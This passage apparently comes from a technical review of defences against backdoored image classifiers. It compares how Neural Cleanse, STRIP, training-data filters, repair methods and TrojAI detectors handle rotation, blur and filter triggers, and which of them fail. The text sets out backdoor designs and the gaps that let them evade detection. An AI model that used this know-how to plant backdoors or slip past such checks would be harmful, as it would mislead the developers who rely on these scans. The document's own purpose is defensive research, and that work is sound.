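to class t, whatever x shows. The search penalises large masks, so it ends with roughly the smallest patch that works. In a clean model, it takes a large patch to turn every animal into a "cat". In a model with a patch backdoor whose target is "cat", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

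An anomaly index measures how far a class stands out. It is the distance between that class's mask size and the median mask size, divided by 1.48 times the median of these distances across all classes. An index above 2 counts as a detected backdoor. For example, if the median mask covers 52 pixels, the median distance is 4.5 pixels, and the mask for "cat" covers 9 pixels, the index for "cat" is 43/(1.48 × 4.5), or about 6.5.

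Wu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on rotation backdoors in four settings. It missed all of them, scoring 1.01 and 1.03 on traffic signs and 0.09 and 0.72 on faces. The patterns it reconstructed didn't look like a trigger either, as expected, because a fixed patch can't rotate an image.

*BATT* reports a similar failure on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse rebuilt the white patch of an ordinary patch attack in the correct corner, but it produced meaningless patterns for the 16° rotation and the six-pixel shift. SentiNet, which looks for the part of a picture that most influences the model's prediction, also found the patch but failed on both transforms.

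This comparison relies on how the patterns look, but a defender can reject a model because of an unusual score, without recognising the trigger. The anomaly scores from Wu and colleagues are therefore better evidence, even though they cover only two angles and two kinds of picture.

### Blending in other pictures

STRIP checks each picture given to a deployed model. It blends the picture with several clean ones and records the model's predictions. A photograph of a dog blended with a horse, then a ship, then a frog will usually produce varied or uncertain predictions. If the picture has a patch that survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the target class.

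STRIP measures this with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

Wu and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 10% of clean pictures. Rejecting pictures at random at that rate would catch 10% of the triggered ones. STRIP did no better than this on signs, catching 9.65% of those rotated by 45° and 10.47% of those rotated by 90°. It caught 1.96% of the faces rotated by 45° and none of those rotated by 90°, because the rotated faces had higher entropy than the ordinary ones.

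They suspect that blending an upright picture into a rotated one makes the backdoor respond less reliably because the blended image contains two orientations. Blur might also stop working as a trigger after blending, since a sharp picture laid over a blurred one brings back sharp edges, but they tested only rotation.

### Filtering the training images

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned images in the training set. Both need a model trained on the suspect data and the activations, or internal values, that each image produces in that model. They work if the activations of poisoned images differ clearly from those of clean images.

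Spectral Signatures finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. If h is an image's activations and h̄ the average, the image's score is

((h − h̄) · v)².

The method removes the highest-scoring images, in a quantity equal to 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images. Activation Clustering groups the activations and discards the suspicious groups.

The table gives Wu and colleagues' results in per cent. They poisoned 0.3% of the sign images (about 118) and 0.1% of the face images (about ten).

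| Images and trigger | Poisoned images caught, Spectral Signatures | Clean images discarded, Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images caught, Activation Clustering | Clean images discarded, Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 45° | 76.75 | 17.80 | 79.82 | 39.91 |
| Signs, 90° | 74.70 | 17.81 | 59.49 | 38.35 |
| Faces, 45° | 4.00 | 15.01 | 76.00 | 13.98 |
| Faces, 90° | 40.00 | 14.97 | 40.00 | 13.94 |

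Some of these averages come from all-or-nothing results. On faces rotated by 90°, Spectral Signatures found no poisoned images in three runs out of five. Its average was 40%, so it must have found all of them in the other two. Wu and colleagues report that the backdoor still worked about 57% of the time on average. That fits, because three runs at the undefended rate of 95.9% and two at zero average 57.5%. Their plots of the activations also vary with the random seed, with poisoned images clearly separate from the clean ones under one seed and mixed in with them under another.

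The paper's text and table don't match on how well Activation Clustering worked on signs. According to the text, the method caught more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs with the 90° trigger and none in the fifth. That would average about 79%, but the table lists 59.49% for 90° and 79.82% for 45°. Either the text names the wrong angle or the table has the two rows swapped, but in either case the method missed every poisoned image in at least one run.

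Even the successful runs discarded many clean images. At 45°, Activation Clustering removed roughly 15,600 clean signs to catch about 94 poisoned ones. For Spectral Signatures on faces, the results match removing 15 pictures of each of the 100 people, presumably because the method could not identify the target person. At most ten of those 1,500 pictures could have been poisoned. At 45°, the filter caught 4% of the poisoned pictures and discarded 15% of the clean ones, so removing pictures at random would have worked better.

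The filters had one advantage on the German traffic signs in GTSRB, which has only about 210 training photographs of the "speed limit 20" sign. The poisoned pictures therefore made up over a third of the images with that label, and anyone who scrolled through the class would have seen them.

Filtering is much less effective against a malicious augmentation routine because the dataset on disk has no poisoned images to remove. The developer would have to save and filter the routine's output.

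### Repairing a suspect model

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model by training it a little longer on clean images. In *BATT*, 30 epochs of fine-tuning hardly affected the rotation and shift backdoors. Pruning, which removes parts of the network, weakened them only when it removed more than 95%, and by then accuracy on clean images had also dropped a lot.

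*BATT* tested two more advanced methods, mode connectivity repair (MCR) and neural attention distillation (NAD). MCR uses clean data to find a path between two sets of weights, then selects a model along that path. NAD trains the suspect model to match the internal attention maps of a cleaner "teacher" network.

Rance and colleagues also report repair tests in an appendix to the workshop version of their paper. They applied three methods to the CIFAR-10 model with the 45° rotation trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after each repair, in per cent.

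| Repair method | Patch, signs (*BATT*) | 16° rotation, signs (*BATT*) | Shift, signs (*BATT*) | 45° rotation, CIFAR-10 (Rance and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCR | 0.14 | 61.97 | 64.48 | – |
| NAD | 0.21 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 9.11 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | – | – | – | 100.00 |
| Adversarial unlearning | – | – | – | 100.00 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning picks out the training images whose loss falls fastest and makes the model unlearn them. Rance and colleagues explain that this can't work when augmentation plants the backdoor, because no fixed set of images carries it.

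Adversarial unlearning needs a separate set of clean images. Rance and colleagues point out that the malicious routine would transform those images too, unless the developer already suspected it and switched it off. Their 100% figure therefore applies to the case where the developer still trusts the routine. They don't report how adversarial unlearning performs on images that have not passed through the routine.

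The two papers report sharply different results for NAD. They used different pictures, angles and training data, so several explanations are possible. One is that the CIFAR-10 model had learned to respond to black corners instead of the tilt. Its trigger would then be a kind of patch, which could explain the result because NAD removed the patch backdoor in *BATT* almost completely. Rance and colleagues also don't give the clean accuracy after the repair. A success rate of 9.11% is about what a working model with no backdoor would score on ten classes, but a badly damaged model could score the same.

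It is also unclear why rotation resisted repair so well in *BATT*. Gidaris and colleagues found that networks use much the same features to judge orientation as to recognize objects. This may be part of the reason, since it could be hard to remove the response to rotation without harming the rest of the model. The pruning result fits this explanation.

### A benchmark with Instagram filters

The most systematic tests of whole-image triggers come from TrojAI, a programme of the US research agency IARPA. It publishes large sets of clean and backdoored models, and competitors build detectors to tell them apart. In its second and third rounds, the models classify artificial traffic signs, and the trigger is either a coloured polygon or one of five Instagram-style filters. For example, one filter turns the picture black and white, and another gives it a strong sepia tone.

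These filters resemble a colour shift more than a rotation. They change every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so Neural Cleanse's search for a fixed patch is poorly suited to finding them. The five filters don't include inversion or Gaussian blur.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that needs no pictures. It uses only the weights of the final layer, which has one row for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies that class's row by the features that earlier layers found in the picture and adds up the results. In common designs these features are never negative.

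During training, a picture labelled "cat" raises the weights in the "cat" row in proportion to its features, and pictures with other labels lower them. A backdoored model is also trained on filtered pictures of dogs, horses and frogs labelled "cat". These pictures keep much of their original appearance, so the features of every class push the "cat" row upwards. Its average weight should end up higher than that of the other rows.

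The detector sorts the rows by average weight and calculates

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

If the largest average is 0.02, the second largest 0 and the smallest −0.03, Q is 0.4. A high value suggests a backdoor.

Fields and colleagues tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. For polygon triggers, the detector at one threshold missed 1% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the clean ones. For filters, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false alarms, but its table gives a miss rate of 16.3%. The table is more believable because it also shows that getting the miss rate for filters below 5% required false alarms on 44.6% of clean models, which would be unnecessary if the detector could reach 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%.

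The signature was clearer when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, especially with filters. The TrojAI attacks poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training images, whereas Wu and colleagues often poisoned well under 1%, so their rotation backdoors might leave a weaker signature. The reasoning also requires a trigger that works on every class. If only tilted stop signs carry the false label, only stop-sign features raise the values in the target row.

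### Searching for a filter

*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) detects backdoors using small, carefully chosen changes to pictures, which can make almost any network misclassify them. In a clean model, a change that works on one picture often fails on another, but in a backdoored model it carries over more readily, probably because it works like the trigger. The detector finds such changes for a set of pictures, applies each change to all the other pictures, and measures how often the model's answers move to a single class.

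A filter alters too many pixels for the usual searches, which keep the total change small. For these triggers, Huster and Ekwedike search for a filter w and apply it as

x + w ∗ x,

where ∗ means that the software slides w across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. They limit the size of w instead of the change to the picture.

Gaussian blur is an operation of this kind, so the search should in principle be able to find a blur trigger if w is wide enough. Rotation is not an operation of this kind, because it moves pixels by different amounts in different parts of the image. Huster and Ekwedike tested neither.

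*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct method. The detector starts with the list of five filters, applies each one to sample pictures from every class, and counts how often the model gives a different answer with high confidence. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data.

Both papers report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

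| Detector | What it uses | Polygon triggers | Filter triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields and colleagues | Final-layer weights | 1.0% missed, 8.6% false alarms | 16.3% missed, 9.0% false alarms |
| Huster and Ekwedike, round 2 | Model and sample pictures | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.86 |
| Huster and Ekwedike, round 3 | Model and sample pictures | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues, round 3 | Answers, sample pictures and the list of filters | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |

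All three detectors did worse on filters than on polygons, but far better than chance. Knowing the possible filters probably helped Zhang and colleagues. However, their figures come from 75 backdoored and 75 clean models in the published training set, while Huster and Ekwedike used separate test models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their detector with ABS on 288 models with both kinds of trigger. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find one that strongly raises the score of a single class whatever the picture shows, then tries to reconstruct a trigger to confirm the suspicion. The two performed almost equally, with an AUC of 0.910 for ABS and 0.903 for the new detector. Neural Cleanse did not work on these models at all. These figures don't measure how well ABS detected the filter triggers alone.

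More recent tools also look for the trigger inside the network instead of among the pixels. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, UNICORN and similar methods generally search for a set of neurons that carry the backdoor. This should work better for image transformations than searching for a patch, but Karayalçin and colleagues consider it a poorer fit for transformers, where a feature doesn't necessarily correspond to particular neurons.

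### Trying the transforms one by one

The failures on rotation and the better results on filters are compatible. Abbasi and colleagues concluded in a 2025 survey that many older tools work against a reusable patch but struggle when the trigger varies from picture to picture, as the pixel changes in a rotation do. But a rotation trigger can be described in a few words, such as "turn it by 45 degrees", so a defender who suspects one can rotate some pictures and check the model's answers.

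The list of plausible transforms is short. Rotation in steps of 5° gives 71 angles, and adding five strengths of blur, colour inversion and a vertical flip makes 78 transforms. Testing them all on 1,000 labelled pictures takes 78,000 classifications. Each of Rance and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training runs involved 15 million, so the test takes very little computation compared with training.

Wu and colleagues did nearly the same thing for rotation when they tested their sign models at angles around the full circle. They did this to study the backdoor, but a defender running the same test would get the same results. The models with 30° and 90° triggers each responded over a range of at least 20°, so testing every 10° would have caught both.

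The test should also include rotated pictures both with and without black corners. If a model has learned to respond to the black corners, a defender who fills them in will miss the backdoor.

In the stop-sign attack, the tilt triggers the backdoor for only one of 43 types of sign. With equal numbers of each type, even a perfect backdoor would send only 2.3% of the tilted pictures to the target class. To find attacks like this, the defender has to look at each class separately, as Zhang and colleagues did with their filters.

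The test can find only the transforms on its list. The detector from Zhang and colleagues had the complete list of filters in advance. A real defender would have to guess which transforms to list, although an attacker who wants the trigger to pass for routine augmentation has a limited choice of them.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Unpoisoned models often do badly on transformed pictures too. The unpoisoned detector in the bottle experiments, for example, missed most bottles turned by 90°. Poor accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and the defender should also check whether the wrong answers fall mostly in one class.

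Clean models can still concentrate their mistakes in particular classes, for instance when a rotation makes one sign or digit look like another. Strong blur leaves little more than broad areas of colour, so a clean model might well assign most blurred photographs to the class with the smoothest pictures.

Zhang and colleagues found that some clean models reacted to a filter almost exactly as backdoored models did. They suspect that ordinary training can create such "natural" backdoors by accident. In their further test on 288 models, most errors were false alarms, and about half of these came from the filter check.

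False alarms matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where a large share of the models have backdoors. If a company scanned 1,000 downloaded models and ten had backdoors, a scan with the error rates that Fields and colleagues found for filters would flag about eight of the ten, along with 89 clean models.

Breaking the answers down by class adds to the difficulty. With 43 types of sign, there are 1,806 ways to mistake one type for another. Across 78 transforms, the defender would have to check more than 140,000 combinations, and some are bound to look suspicious even in a clean model.

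The best comparison for a downloaded model is one of the same design that the defender has trained with trusted data and code. If both models label half the blurred animals "frog", blur is probably just a weakness of that design, but if only the downloaded model does so, a backdoor is much more likely. The comparison is essential for attacks that make a detector miss an object, because clean detectors also miss objects often. The hiding attack on bottles raised the miss rate much less at 90° than at 15°, so a defender would need more test pictures to confirm it at 90°.

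A false alarm could still be useful to a developer without a trusted model. If a model labels nearly every blurred animal "frog", it is unreliable on blurred pictures whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

### Reading the weights of vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues reported in 2026 that defences which work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. They also proposed a check designed for transformers that needs no images and takes about a minute per model.

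The check looks for shortcuts from the early layers to the answer. For each class, it compares the weights that produce that class's score with the output weights of the first few layers. If some early weights align strongly with one class and hardly at all with the others, that class is probably a target.

The check easily found backdoors triggered by a slight warp or by reduced colour depth. Its results for another faint trigger were borderline, and it failed on patches. Neural Cleanse shows the reverse pattern. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that a faint change across the whole image is visible in every small square that a transformer processes, so the model can recognise it early, while recognising a patch depends on where the patch is.

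Blur affects every square too, so the check might find it. Rotation is harder to predict. A 45° turn slightly softens the whole image, but a network may need to compare several squares to tell that an object is tilted. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test rotation, blur or inversion.

Their other main result is that removing a single internal direction disables most backdoors. This is of limited use to a defender, because they had to know the trigger to find the direction. If the trigger is a transform, however, a defender could identify it from the list. For example, if a model classifies every picture turned by 45° as "cat", the upright and turned pictures are the pairs that the method needs. On CIFAR-10, removing the direction cut the average attack success rate to 0.3%, and the models then classified 84.6% of the triggered pictures correctly. This would be worth trying on a rotation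 backdoor.

### When a repair removes only the trigger

A repaired model may still have a backdoor even if it no longer responds to the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* with patches, blended pictures, warps and triggers that vary from image to image. After repair with NAD, the original triggers on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 7% to 10% of the time, but other patterns that the researchers optimised for each picture succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. After repair with BAN, a newer method, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74% to 87%.

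These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Small changes optimised for each picture can push even a clean network towards almost any answer. Abad and colleagues tried to rule this out by making their patterns move the model's internal values in the same direction as the original trigger. Running the same search on models that never had a backdoor would be a more convincing test, but the researchers describe clean-model results only for the original triggers, which had no effect.

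Abad and colleagues also argue that their finding makes detection easier, since a defender can look for any pattern that activates the backdoor and need not recover the original. The Neural Cleanse results for rotation don't support this. Neural Cleanse could use any small patch that led to the target class, and its scores still looked normal. But it needs one patch that works on every picture, while Abad and colleagues optimised a new pattern for each picture.

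A much simpler experiment with rotation supports their main point. With ±45° augmentation, the 30° backdoor in Wu and colleagues' sign model moved to larger angles instead of disappearing. Rance and colleagues tested their NAD-repaired model only with the original trigger, so their 9.11% result doesn't show whether the backdoor was gone or had moved to another angle. After repairing a model, a defender should therefore test every transform on the list again, at every angle and strength.
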